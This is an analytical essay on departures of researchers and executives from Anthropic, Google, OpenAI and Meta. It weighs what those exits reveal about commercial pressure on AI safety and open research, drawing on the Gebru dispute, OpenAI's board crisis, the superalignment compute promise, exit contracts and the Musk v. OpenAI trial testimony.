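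Anthropic became more commercial as it grew. Anthropic (2021) planned to spend its first investment on computationally intensive research and on prototypes. By its second funding round, when it had about 40 employees, it was working towards "usable, integrated AI systems", and by the third it had products on the market. Fortune (2023) put its funding from Google, Salesforce and Amazon in the billions of dollars. In February 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Fortune, 2026) covered Amodei's remarks on balancing safety against commercial pressure. A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI were both moving towards stock market listings.

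Anthropic's shift to commercial work is weak evidence of what its founders believed in 2020, though critics can call it hypocrisy. The company needed the same expensive chips as OpenAI and found the same ways to pay for them. The shift probably shows more about whether leaving helps. If a lab whose founders wanted it to be three-quarters a public-good company still had to compete for customers within a few years, the pressure comes mainly from the cost of building leading models, and researchers cannot escape it by changing employers. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Anthropic kept to Amodei's 75%, since its figures for research spending can include work on the next product.

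### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the harm that AI systems could do. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. The paper warned about the race to build ever larger language models. Training them used a lot of energy, and the people harmed by the environmental effects were often not those who benefited. The models' training data was too large for anyone to inspect and contained the prejudices of the web. Readers could also mistake fluent text for understanding, when the model was only putting together likely sequences of words, like a parrot.

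Google had a commercial interest in the subject. By then it was using BERT, one of the models the paper discussed, to help process almost every English-language search.

In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked who had objected and why. She set conditions for staying and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet them. She also sent a message to an internal group for women in research and their allies, criticising how Google treated staff from under-represented groups and suggesting that colleagues stop putting effort into its diversity programmes. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect and that parts of the message were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru replied that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

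Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, defended the decision in an email to staff that Google later made public. Dean wrote that the authors had submitted the paper a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that they had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team answered that nobody enforced a two-week rule. By their count of internal records, about half of all papers reached reviewers a day or less before the deadline.

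Dean's scientific complaint had some substance. The paper cited an estimate that one method of designing and training a language model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In April 2021 a group of researchers that included Dean calculated that the process had actually emitted about 3.2 tonnes, nearly 90 times less. But reviewers routinely ask authors to correct figures or add references, so a gap in the literature review does not explain why Google wanted its employees' names off the paper. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021.

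Documents about other papers are better evidence of the motive, because Gebru's conflict with her managers cannot explain Google's instructions to other researchers. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race or gender. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. A manager told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in a paper about systems that recommend content.

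Google probably tried to stop the paper at least partly for commercial reasons, to protect its reputation and products, since it was doing the same to other research. The end of Gebru's employment seems more like a management conflict. It came after she gave Google an ultimatum and sent an angry message, and many companies would have reacted badly to those whatever the paper was about. But she would not have given the ultimatum if Google had not tried to stop the paper.

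Gebru's case does well on most of the checks. She named the paper, the managers' demand and the deadline, all of which others could confirm or deny. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter that supported her and criticized their employer, although most had no first-hand knowledge of the review. Both sides' emails became public within days. A year later she founded a non-profit research institute, which was consistent with her complaint. The check on cost is less useful because she did not choose to leave that day, though she took a real risk by setting conditions. The case is strong evidence that Google restricted critical research, even if it had grounds to dismiss her.

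Mitchell's dismissal in February 2021 adds little to that. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used a program to search her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Both statements may be true, but they describe the aftermath of the first conflict and have little to do with what Google was willing to publish.

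Samy Bengio, a research director and Gebru's manager, resigned in April 2021. He had written publicly that he was stunned by her exit, and Google had since moved the Ethical AI team out of his organisation. The timing and the reorganisation make a link likely, but his farewell email did not mention the dispute, and he went to Apple, which has a more secretive reputation than Google. Because he gave no reason for leaving and made no sacrifice by doing so, his resignation is mainly evidence that trust had broken down between him and Google, and very slight evidence about Google's approach to publishing research.

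### Those who left because Google would not launch

While Gebru's team was warning about large language models, other researchers at Google were frustrated that the company would not let the public use them. Daniel De Freitas had led the development of Meena, a chatbot that Google described in a January 2020 paper but did not release. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the design behind modern language models, joined him and predicted in an internal memo that such systems would become central to computing. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the two had pressed Google to demonstrate the chatbot publicly and add it to the company's voice assistant. Executives refused, saying it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

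Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked them to stay but did not promise a launch. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, which let users talk to invented characters. Shazeer, who has since returned to Google and left again, later said that large companies would not launch anything fun because they saw too much risk to their brands.

Character.AI's founders left Google because it would not release a particular chatbot, which is the opposite of the usual complaint about commercial pressure. Theirs is among the clearest cases of the period because both companies' later actions confirmed the complaint. Character.AI put its own chatbot online in September 2022, while Google did not open a general chatbot to the public until March 2023, under pressure from OpenAI's ChatGPT. The founders gave up secure, well-paid jobs, but the sacrifice looks small given that investors valued their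 company at $1 billion by March 2023.

Shazeer and De Freitas left because they wanted Google to sell more of its research, and sooner, so they were not driven out by commercialisation. Google's caution may have been reasonable. In 2024 a mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. A lawsuit does not prove fault, but safety reviewers at Google could have worried about this kind of harm.

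Google's caution may also have been commercial. It earned most of its money from advertising beside search results, so it had a lot to lose if a chatbot insulted users or invented facts, or if a researcher published a paper on how such systems go wrong. A wish to protect that business could have led Google to block both Gebru's paper and Shazeer's chatbot. If so, commercial pressure can lead a lab to hold back criticism and inventions, as well as to launch products.

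*Attention Is All You Need*, published in 2017, introduced the Transformer, the design that almost all large language models rely on. Shazeer was one of the paper's eight authors, all of whom had left Google by 2023.

| Author | Left Google | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | 2017 | Co-founded NEAR, first an AI and then a blockchain company |
| Aidan Gomez | By 2019 | Co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses |
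| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Co-founded Inceptive, which designs RNA medicines |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | Joined OpenAI |
| Noam Shazeer | 2021 | Co-founded Character.AI |
| Ashish Vaswani | 2021 | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI |
| Niki Parmar | 2021 | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI |
| Llion Jones | 2023 | Co-founded Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo |

This list is less remarkable than it looks, though people often cite it as proof that Google mismanaged its best researchers. If 15% of such researchers leave each year, each author had a 62% chance of leaving within six years, and the chance that all eight would leave is about 2%. At 29% a year, the rate suggested by how long Anthropic's and Thinking Machines' founders stayed, that chance is about 33%. The true figure may be higher still for authors this famous, because investors were keen to back them. Gomez was an intern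 when he worked on the paper, so nobody would have expected him to stay.

Their reasons differed as well. Parmar told the Financial Times in 2023 that work was slow because Google wanted to improve its existing products, and that she had left to build new ones. Jones complained of bureaucracy. Uszkoreit wanted to apply the technology to biology, which had little to do with Google's main business. Seven of the eight founded companies. None of these three said they had left to protect research from commerce. Their exits are modest evidence that Google was slow to turn research into new products, and do not support the claim that it was commercialising too fast.

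## 2023 and 2024: the board dispute and the safety departures at OpenAI

In the year beginning November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, and the company lost its chief scientist, its chief technology officer and the leaders of several safety teams. People who think products have displaced safety research often cite these departures. They are better documented than most, because journalists obtained OpenAI's exit contracts in 2024 and several people who left testified under oath in 2026.

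### Altman's removal and return

OpenAI released ChatGPT, its first mass-market product, in November 2022. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, bringing its total to $13 billion. Microsoft's three investments gave it a licence to sell OpenAI's technology and a say in major decisions about commercialising it, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered the later trial. But the board of OpenAI's non-profit still controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors.

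OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. Four directors voted for the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. OpenAI (2023) announced that Mira Murati would be interim chief executive. The board said in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Greg Brockman, the president, resigned the same day.

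Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and 745 of the 770 signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he deeply regretted his role. The board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him, and Toner and McCauley gave up their seats.

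The letter is weak evidence that the staff thought Altman was honest. Employees had been about to sell shares to investors at a valuation of $86 billion, and his removal put that sale in doubt. Toner later said that many employees had also feared retaliation if they did not support him.

Even the two executives who had complained about Altman helped bring him back. Sutskever testified that he changed his vote because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. Murati had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted Altman to stay, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She thought the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

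Altman's return is better evidence of commercial pressure than his removal. The board removed him using the power that was supposed to keep investors from controlling OpenAI. The decision lasted less than a week because the staff could move together to a company with enough money and chips to employ them all, and the board's legal control was of little use without the people who built OpenAI's models.

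### What the board objected to

Sutskever collected much of the evidence against Altman. At the request of other directors, he wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his testimony that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". He also confirmed that Altman had undermined executives and set them against one another.

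That testimony shows that Sutskever had wanted Altman out long before OpenAI's developer conference, which took place eleven days before the dismissal. Altman presented a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, and customisable versions of ChatGPT there, and some reporters thought this push for products had provoked the board. The testimony weakens that popular explanation, although the conference may have added to the tension.

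Some of the complaints about honesty concerned safety. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release, and that he was not telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO*). Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board of directors had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT because nobody had informed it properly. In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2024), Warren and another member of Congress cited reports that a test of Microsoft's search engine in India in 2022 had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 before the safety board approved it.

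The directors did not say they had dismissed Altman for commercialising OpenAI too quickly. Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati as interim chief executive for two days, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The review also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. But the new board had commissioned the review, and outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached their conclusions because OpenAI did not publish a full report.

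Sutskever's document does not entirely fit the summary, because in it he also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the directors were worried about their ability to oversee safety rather than about a particular dangerous product. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the board had been "structured to resist pressure from investors". It could only do that if managers kept it informed, because directors cannot decide whether a launch is premature if they learn of it afterwards.

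The dismissal is good evidence that OpenAI's directors no longer trusted the information they needed to limit commercial decisions. It is much weaker evidence that those decisions were wrong or that research was suffering, because a board could reasonably dismiss a chief executive it thought dishonest even if the organisation had no commercial business.

### The promise of 20%

OpenAI's treatment of its superalignment team is more direct evidence about research. The company announced the team in July 2023 and put Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge. The team was to work on aligning AI systems much more intelligent than humans, which means getting them to do what people intend.

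At the time, developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This method stops working when people can no longer tell which answer is better. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run it on a very large amount of compute. OpenAI gave itself four years. It also planned to deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether its tests would catch them.

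OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. This meant a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, an amount that would not grow with the company. Many people remember the promise as a larger one, a fifth of all the company's computing. If OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in July 2023 and doubled its total every year, the 20 promised units would be 10% of the total after one year and about 1% after four.

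The promise also did not specify which teams' computing counted or set a schedule. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their computing too. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

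OpenAI reportedly set each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request more chips between budget meetings. About half a dozen people familiar with the superalignment team told Kahn that its budget never came close to 20% of the July 2023 total and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. According to the reporting, Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

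The team still produced some research. In an experiment published in December 2023, it used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. The small model labelled examples, often wrongly, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on those labels. On language tasks, with a training method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answers when they differed from the labels, it performed about as well as GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had partly overcome the errors in the labels, but it still did worse than when trained on correct ones. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of chips kept the team from trying its more ambitious ideas.

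### Sutskever and Leike leave

Sutskever did not go back to work after the board crisis, and on 14 May 2024 he announced that he was leaving. In a farewell that Fortune (2024) reproduced, he wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman and its other leaders. Leike resigned at almost the same time, and on 17 May he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

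OpenAI closed the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer statement, he and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as each new model raised the stakes. They emphasised rigorous testing of the models under development, which Kahn understood as a move away from research on how to make future, more powerful models safe. Altman and Brockman did not answer the complaint about compute.

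Leike's resignation does well on the five checks. He said specifically that his team lacked compute, and several people confirmed this anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs at OpenAI. The company had publicly promised the team compute before the quarrel. He soon joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research, which is consistent with his complaint, though he gave up less than someone leaving the industry would have. The most useful document would be the team's actual compute budget, which nobody has published.

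Whether OpenAI broke its promise is harder to judge than many critics suggest. It closed the team ten months into a four-year commitment, so it could in theory have kept the promise later through other teams. But a company that intended to do so would have had little reason to close the team or keep refusing its requests.

OpenAI may have refused the team's requests for compute for reasons other than demand from products. Sutskever, the team's most powerful advocate, had tried to remove the chief executive. Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account and said that access to compute became worse after the crisis, which is consistent with Sutskever's loss of influence, or even with retaliation. Another source said that the problem had existed from the beginning. If that is right, the power struggle cannot be the whole explanation, and competing demand from other projects becomes more likely.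 OpenAI's leaders may also have thought that testing current models was a better way to make AI safe.

It would help to know whether OpenAI refused other researchers' requests for chips as often. If everyone was short of them, the superalignment team's experience shows scarcity more than a low regard for safety. But OpenAI had publicly promised chips for this team's subject in particular, and such a promise matters most when chips are scarce.

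Sutskever's exit is less informative than Leike's. Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate but did not work at OpenAI, said that Sutskever had wanted significant resources for safety while Altman, who was interested in profits, had not. Sutskever gave a different reason in an October 2025 deposition that Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* describes: "I had a big new vision". He had founded Safe Superintelligence by then, so this answer also suited his company.

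### The exit contracts

On the day Leike published his criticism, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's contracts penalised former employees for criticising the company. OpenAI paid employees partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. Units vested, meaning that the employee had earned them, after a certain time at the company. People normally expect to keep vested pay when they leave.

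OpenAI's documents allowed it to take the units back. A departing employee had to sign a release giving up legal claims against the company, and anyone who refused could lose all their vested units. The separation agreement OpenAI gave them to sign also contained a non-disparagement clause that barred them from ever criticising the company, and they were not allowed to reveal that the clause existed. Vox reported that OpenAI gave some people only seven days to sign. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional share sales that were their main chance to turn their units into cash.

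Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign the exit agreement when he left in April 2024. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". The New York Times valued the equity he risked losing at about $1.7 million, the great majority of what his family owned. OpenAI later withdrew its threat to cancel the equity, but he could not have known it would when he refused to sign.

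Few people would risk most of their wealth to keep the right to criticise a company, so Kokotajlo's sincerity is hard to doubt. But he did not run the superalignment team or decide its budget, and taking that risk is much weaker evidence that he judged OpenAI's leaders correctly.

After Vox's report, Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the provision. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested units and was correcting its paperwork. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that Altman had signed, possibly without reading every clause, and that allowed OpenAI to take back vested units. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units, and it released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the obligation was mutual.

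The contracts make earlier silence nearly useless as evidence of contentment. Suppose half of all leavers are unhappy with a company, and 40% of the unhappy ones would criticise it publicly if nothing stopped them. Someone who leaves silently then has a 38% chance of being unhappy, so silence is mildly reassuring. If a contract reduces the share of unhappy leavers who speak to 5%, that chance rises to 49%, almost the same as the 50% for all leavers.

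Sutskever's warm farewell came three days before Vox's report, while the terms were still in force. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $5 billion by November 2025. It is not public whether he had signed the clause or how much the money influenced him, and he may just have wanted to leave politely. But two years later he testified that Altman's conduct had not been conducive "to any grand goal", including safe AGI. This is hard to reconcile with the confidence he had expressed in Altman's leadership.

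OpenAI's reversal did not make former employees completely free to talk. They still had to protect confidential information, and many still owned units whose value depended on the company's reputation, so silence after May 2024 is only slightly better evidence than silence before it.

### Kokotajlo's count

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that departures that year had left about 16. He thought people had been giving up individually rather than staging a coordinated protest. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing safe and capable systems.

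A loss of 14 people out of 30 in a year would be far above normal turnover. If each person independently had a 15% chance of leaving in a year, a loss that large would happen about once in 26,000 years. If the chance were 29%, as suggested by the average stay of some founders who left OpenAI, the probability would be about 3% a year. But the members' decisions were not independent, because they had lost their leaders, OpenAI had closed one of their teams, and several had friends at Anthropic. The figures are a good reason to look for a common cause, but they cannot show whether it was commercial pressure, the aftermath of the board crisis or a better offer elsewhere.

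Kokotajlo had left in April, so he depended partly on former colleagues for his later figures. He also had to decide whom to count, and apparently included people who studied the dangers of future, more capable systems but left out most of those who made current products safer. Lilian Weng, then vice-president of research and safety, later wrote that the safety systems organisation she had built had more than 80 people. If the two figures cover mostly different people, OpenAI could have been increasing its spending on product safety while research on superintelligence shrank.

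That would fit the priorities Altman and Brockman described in May. It would also suit a company with customers, since preventing a chatbot from giving harmful answers this year protects its revenue, unlike research on a system that does not yet exist. The count is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI lost one kind of safety researcher, but not a measure of all its safety work. Some of those who left continued the same research at Anthropic, so the field did not lose them all.

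### The departures after Leike

Six well-known people announced between August and November 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI. Most of them said nothing against it.

| Name | Post at OpenAI | Announced | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | Co-founder, in charge of alignment research after Leike | 5 August | To focus on alignment and return to hands-on work, at Anthropic |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | 25 September | To have time for her own exploration |
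| Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | 25 September | To take a break |
| Barret Zoph | Vice-president of research | 25 September | To explore new opportunities |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on preparing for AGI | 23 October | To publish more freely and be more independent |
| Lilian Weng | Vice-president of research and safety | 8 November | To "reset and explore something new" |

Schulman's statement is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that these exits were a single protest. He wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. He had taken over Leike's responsibilities and was joining the same rival Leike had joined, so he knew the subject and had no obvious need to flatter OpenAI. He might have wanted to avoid a quarrel with old colleagues, but he could have done that by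 saying nothing about the company's support.

Schulman and Leike could both be right. Leike was describing the months before May 2024, and OpenAI may have become more generous after the public embarrassment. They may also have judged its support by different standards, since Leike had led a team that was promised 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured, and Schulman had not. Still, Schulman cared enough about alignment to change employers for it and did not blame commercial pressure, which is evidence against the idea that OpenAI had stopped supporting the work altogether.

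Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced their departures on the same day. Altman said that they had decided independently and that OpenAI had handled the changes together because of the timing of Murati's decision. If so, the shared date is weak evidence that they left for the same reason. Reuters reported that day that OpenAI planned to restructure so that its non-profit would no longer control the business, but none of the three mentioned the plan.

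According to Kahn's sources, McGrew told the superalignment team that it could not have more chips, and Murati took part in those decisions. Leike had asked for the chips, so his departure and theirs should not be counted as one protest, even though all three left in the same year and Murati had complained about Altman.

Murati's position was probably more mixed than either label suggests. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that she had repeatedly postponed products because she thought they were not ready. It also reported that safety staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o, which OpenAI wanted to launch in May before a Google conference. An OpenAI spokesperson had told the Washington Post that the launch was stressful for employees but that the company had not cut corners. Murati could have resisted some launches and still given products most of the chips. Her later testimony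 suggests that her relationship with Altman also mattered, though her farewell did not mention it. Zoph and Weng later joined her in founding Thinking Machines Lab.

Brundage gave the clearest reason for leaving that related to open research. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he considered important. He accepted that a company needs some limits on publishing, and had helped write OpenAI's, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he could advise governments more credibly from outside.

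Brundage's account is convincing partly because he was fair to the company. He said he had achieved much of what he set out to do there and that OpenAI had offered to support his future work. His move to independent, non-profit research was consistent with his complaint about publishing. His case shows how a company's growing prominence can make a job less attractive to someone who values the freedom to publish, as one would expect from Stern's study of biologists' job offers. It does not show that OpenAI blocked his work to protect revenue, because a company under constant political and legal scrutiny would review policy papers carefully even if it had no revenue to protect.

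Weng left after seven years and expressed confidence in the safety team she had built. Taken at face value, her statement is slight evidence that product safety was not in crisis, but Sutskever's farewell is a reason not to rely heavily on such praise.

Altman later offered an explanation for OpenAI's loss of safety researchers in a New Yorker profile, which The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He said that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of the traditional work on AI safety. This supports the idea that some researchers left because they disagreed with him about safety, though he may have disliked that work for reasons other than its lack of profit.

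### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Witnesses risked prosecution if they lied, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge them, so their testimony deserves more trust than a departing employee's farewell post. But several had an interest in the result, since Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and Murati and Sutskever ran their own AI companies.

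Sutskever also had a financial reason to be kind to OpenAI, since his stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, but he criticised Altman anyway. He testified that the superalignment team had been doing "the most important work for the long term", but in the reports of his testimony, he does not blame the team's closure on products.

Sutskever also helped OpenAI's defence. He recalled that in 2017 its founders realised they would need a very large computer and discussed for-profit structures to pay for it. Musk had not objected to making a profit, he said, but had demanded control and most of the financial benefit. This account made it harder for Musk to argue that OpenAI had betrayed a principle he had always held by becoming commercial. During the 2023 crisis, the remaining directors had also met Anthropic to discuss a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI.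 Sutskever said he had not been excited by the idea.

Murati's evidence was also mixed. She said that Altman had told different people opposite things, had undermined her as chief technology officer and had been "creating chaos". The false statement about safety review is the most serious part of her testimony, because the review was supposed to delay an unsafe launch. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify about non-profits, said that no board should accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. Yet Murati had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, evidently because she thought OpenAI would be worse off without him.

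Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products during her time there. She had worked on the AGI Readiness team, which Brundage advised and which OpenAI dissolved in late 2024. The company let team members look for other posts, but she left because she could not find one where she could continue the work she cared about. She also testified that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without such work. The directors who joined after Altman's return had also worried her because they lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

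The strongest part of Campbell's testimony is her account of her own team's closure, which she knew about directly. Her statement about the company's direction is a general impression, and she did not see how managers divided the compute. Piedmont Exedra's report of her evidence dates the superalignment team's closure to the end of 2024. That date must belong to the closure of her own team, because Kahn reported the superalignment team's closure in May, within days of Leike's resignation.

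OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether developing AI required huge amounts of compute, of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This was a central disagreement in the trial. If OpenAI's mission is to build AGI itself, it needs billions of dollars, and selling products is a way to pay for the research. If the mission is to make sure AGI benefits people, whoever builds it, OpenAI might have done more with less compute and fewer customers. Researchers who hold the second view could see commercialisation as a loss even if it doubled the research budget.

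Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. A lawyer for Microsoft pointed out that the non-profit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion and asked Schizer whether OpenAI was unable to afford any part of its mission. Schizer answered that the non-profit could have had even more money if its board had done its job. The exchange shows that commerce had made the non-profit rich, but not whether any of that wealth reached the researchers who had asked for chips in 2023.

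Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, also supported the company and spoke well of Altman's leadership. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said that when he told Musk years earlier that racing to build AGI would be unsafe, Musk called him a jackass. His colleagues later gave him a small trophy with the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety". His testimony is useful because it gives the view of a safety-minded employee who stayed, a group that lists of departures leave out, though a current employee also has reasons to be loyal.

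The trial was not going to settle how OpenAI had treated its safety researchers. Before an expert on AI risk was due to testify, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that "This is not a trial on the safety of AI", Local News Matters reported. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk promised to appeal. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* quotes a trial lawyer, Ray Seilie, who said the case did not answer its central question of how freely a non-profit can restructure after making commitments to donors and the public.

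## 2022 to 2026: departures from companies that released open models

Some observers treat the loss of a well-known researcher as an early sign that a company will stop sharing its work. Companies known for open weights are a good test of this idea, because anyone can check whether a model is available to download. If departures are a reliable sign, they should usually come before a company closes its models and seldom before it opens more of them. Meta, Stability AI and Alibaba made their names in AI with open models, and all three lost people who had built those models.

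### FAIR and the authors of Llama

Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, lost its independence in stages. In June 2022 Meta broke up its central AI organisation, assigned most of the teams to product groups and moved FAIR into Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets. Jerome Pesenti, the vice-president in charge of AI, left the same month. In February 2023 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up a product group for generative AI, which took over the language models FAIR had started developing.

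Meta's AI research lab, FAIR, published its first Llama model in February 2023. It gave the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use, and within about a week someone had leaked them online. The Llama paper had 14 authors, and 11 of them had left Meta by May 2025, according to Business Insider. Two of those who left, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had co-founded the Paris company Mistral in 2023, and three others had joined it.

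Eleven departures in two and a quarter years is more than ordinary turnover would explain. If each author had a 15% chance of leaving in any year, the chance of losing 11 or more in that time would be about one in 3,000. At the higher turnover estimate of 29% a year, it would be about 5%. Both calculations treat the departures as independent, but they were not, since five of the 11 went to the same company. Press reports from 2023 also described the Llama team competing for chips with another Meta team that had its own language model. Both were research teams, so the dispute is weak evidence that product work was taking compute from research.

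Meta became more open as these people left. In July 2023 it allowed most companies to use Llama 2 commercially, and a year later it released the weights of its largest model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg argued at the time that Meta could afford this because it did not make its money selling access to models. If the authors' exits in 2023 were a warning, they came about three years before Meta closed a flagship model.

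Mistral withheld the weights of a flagship model without losing its founders. It released its first model in September 2023 with open weights and a very permissive licence. Five months later, it offered the more capable Mistral Large only as a paid service.

Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's FAIR lab, announced on 1 April 2025 that she would leave after eight years. She wrote that Meta was preparing for its next chapter and that it was time to make room for others. Four days later Meta released Llama 4 with open weights. Pineau soon joined Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, so her exit does not look like a protest against commerce. In April 2025 some insiders told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed and called the change a new beginning for the lab, but within the year he decided to leave Meta.

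### The new lab and LeCun's exit

Llama 4 disappointed many developers, and some could not reproduce the scores Meta had published. Zuckerberg then rebuilt the company's AI work around new people. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Meta also began hiring researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*. Wang's organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, absorbed FAIR.

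The first clear signs that Meta might close its models came in July 2025, while LeCun was still at the company. The New York Times reported that leading members of Meta's new lab had discussed developing a closed model. Two weeks later, Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR, its AI product teams and its AI infrastructure teams, but spared the new group that was building its largest models. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. A layoff can be better evidence of a company's priorities than a resignation, because the company chooses who goes. Here Meta favoured one large project over both FAIR and the product teams, so the cuts do not show a simple shift from research to products.

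LeCun's plan to leave became public on 11 November, when Smith (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that he would start his own company. He confirmed it about a week later. He decided to leave partly because he thinks the text that language models learn from contains too little information about how the physical world behaves. He wants to build "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data to predict the consequences of actions, so that a machine can plan.

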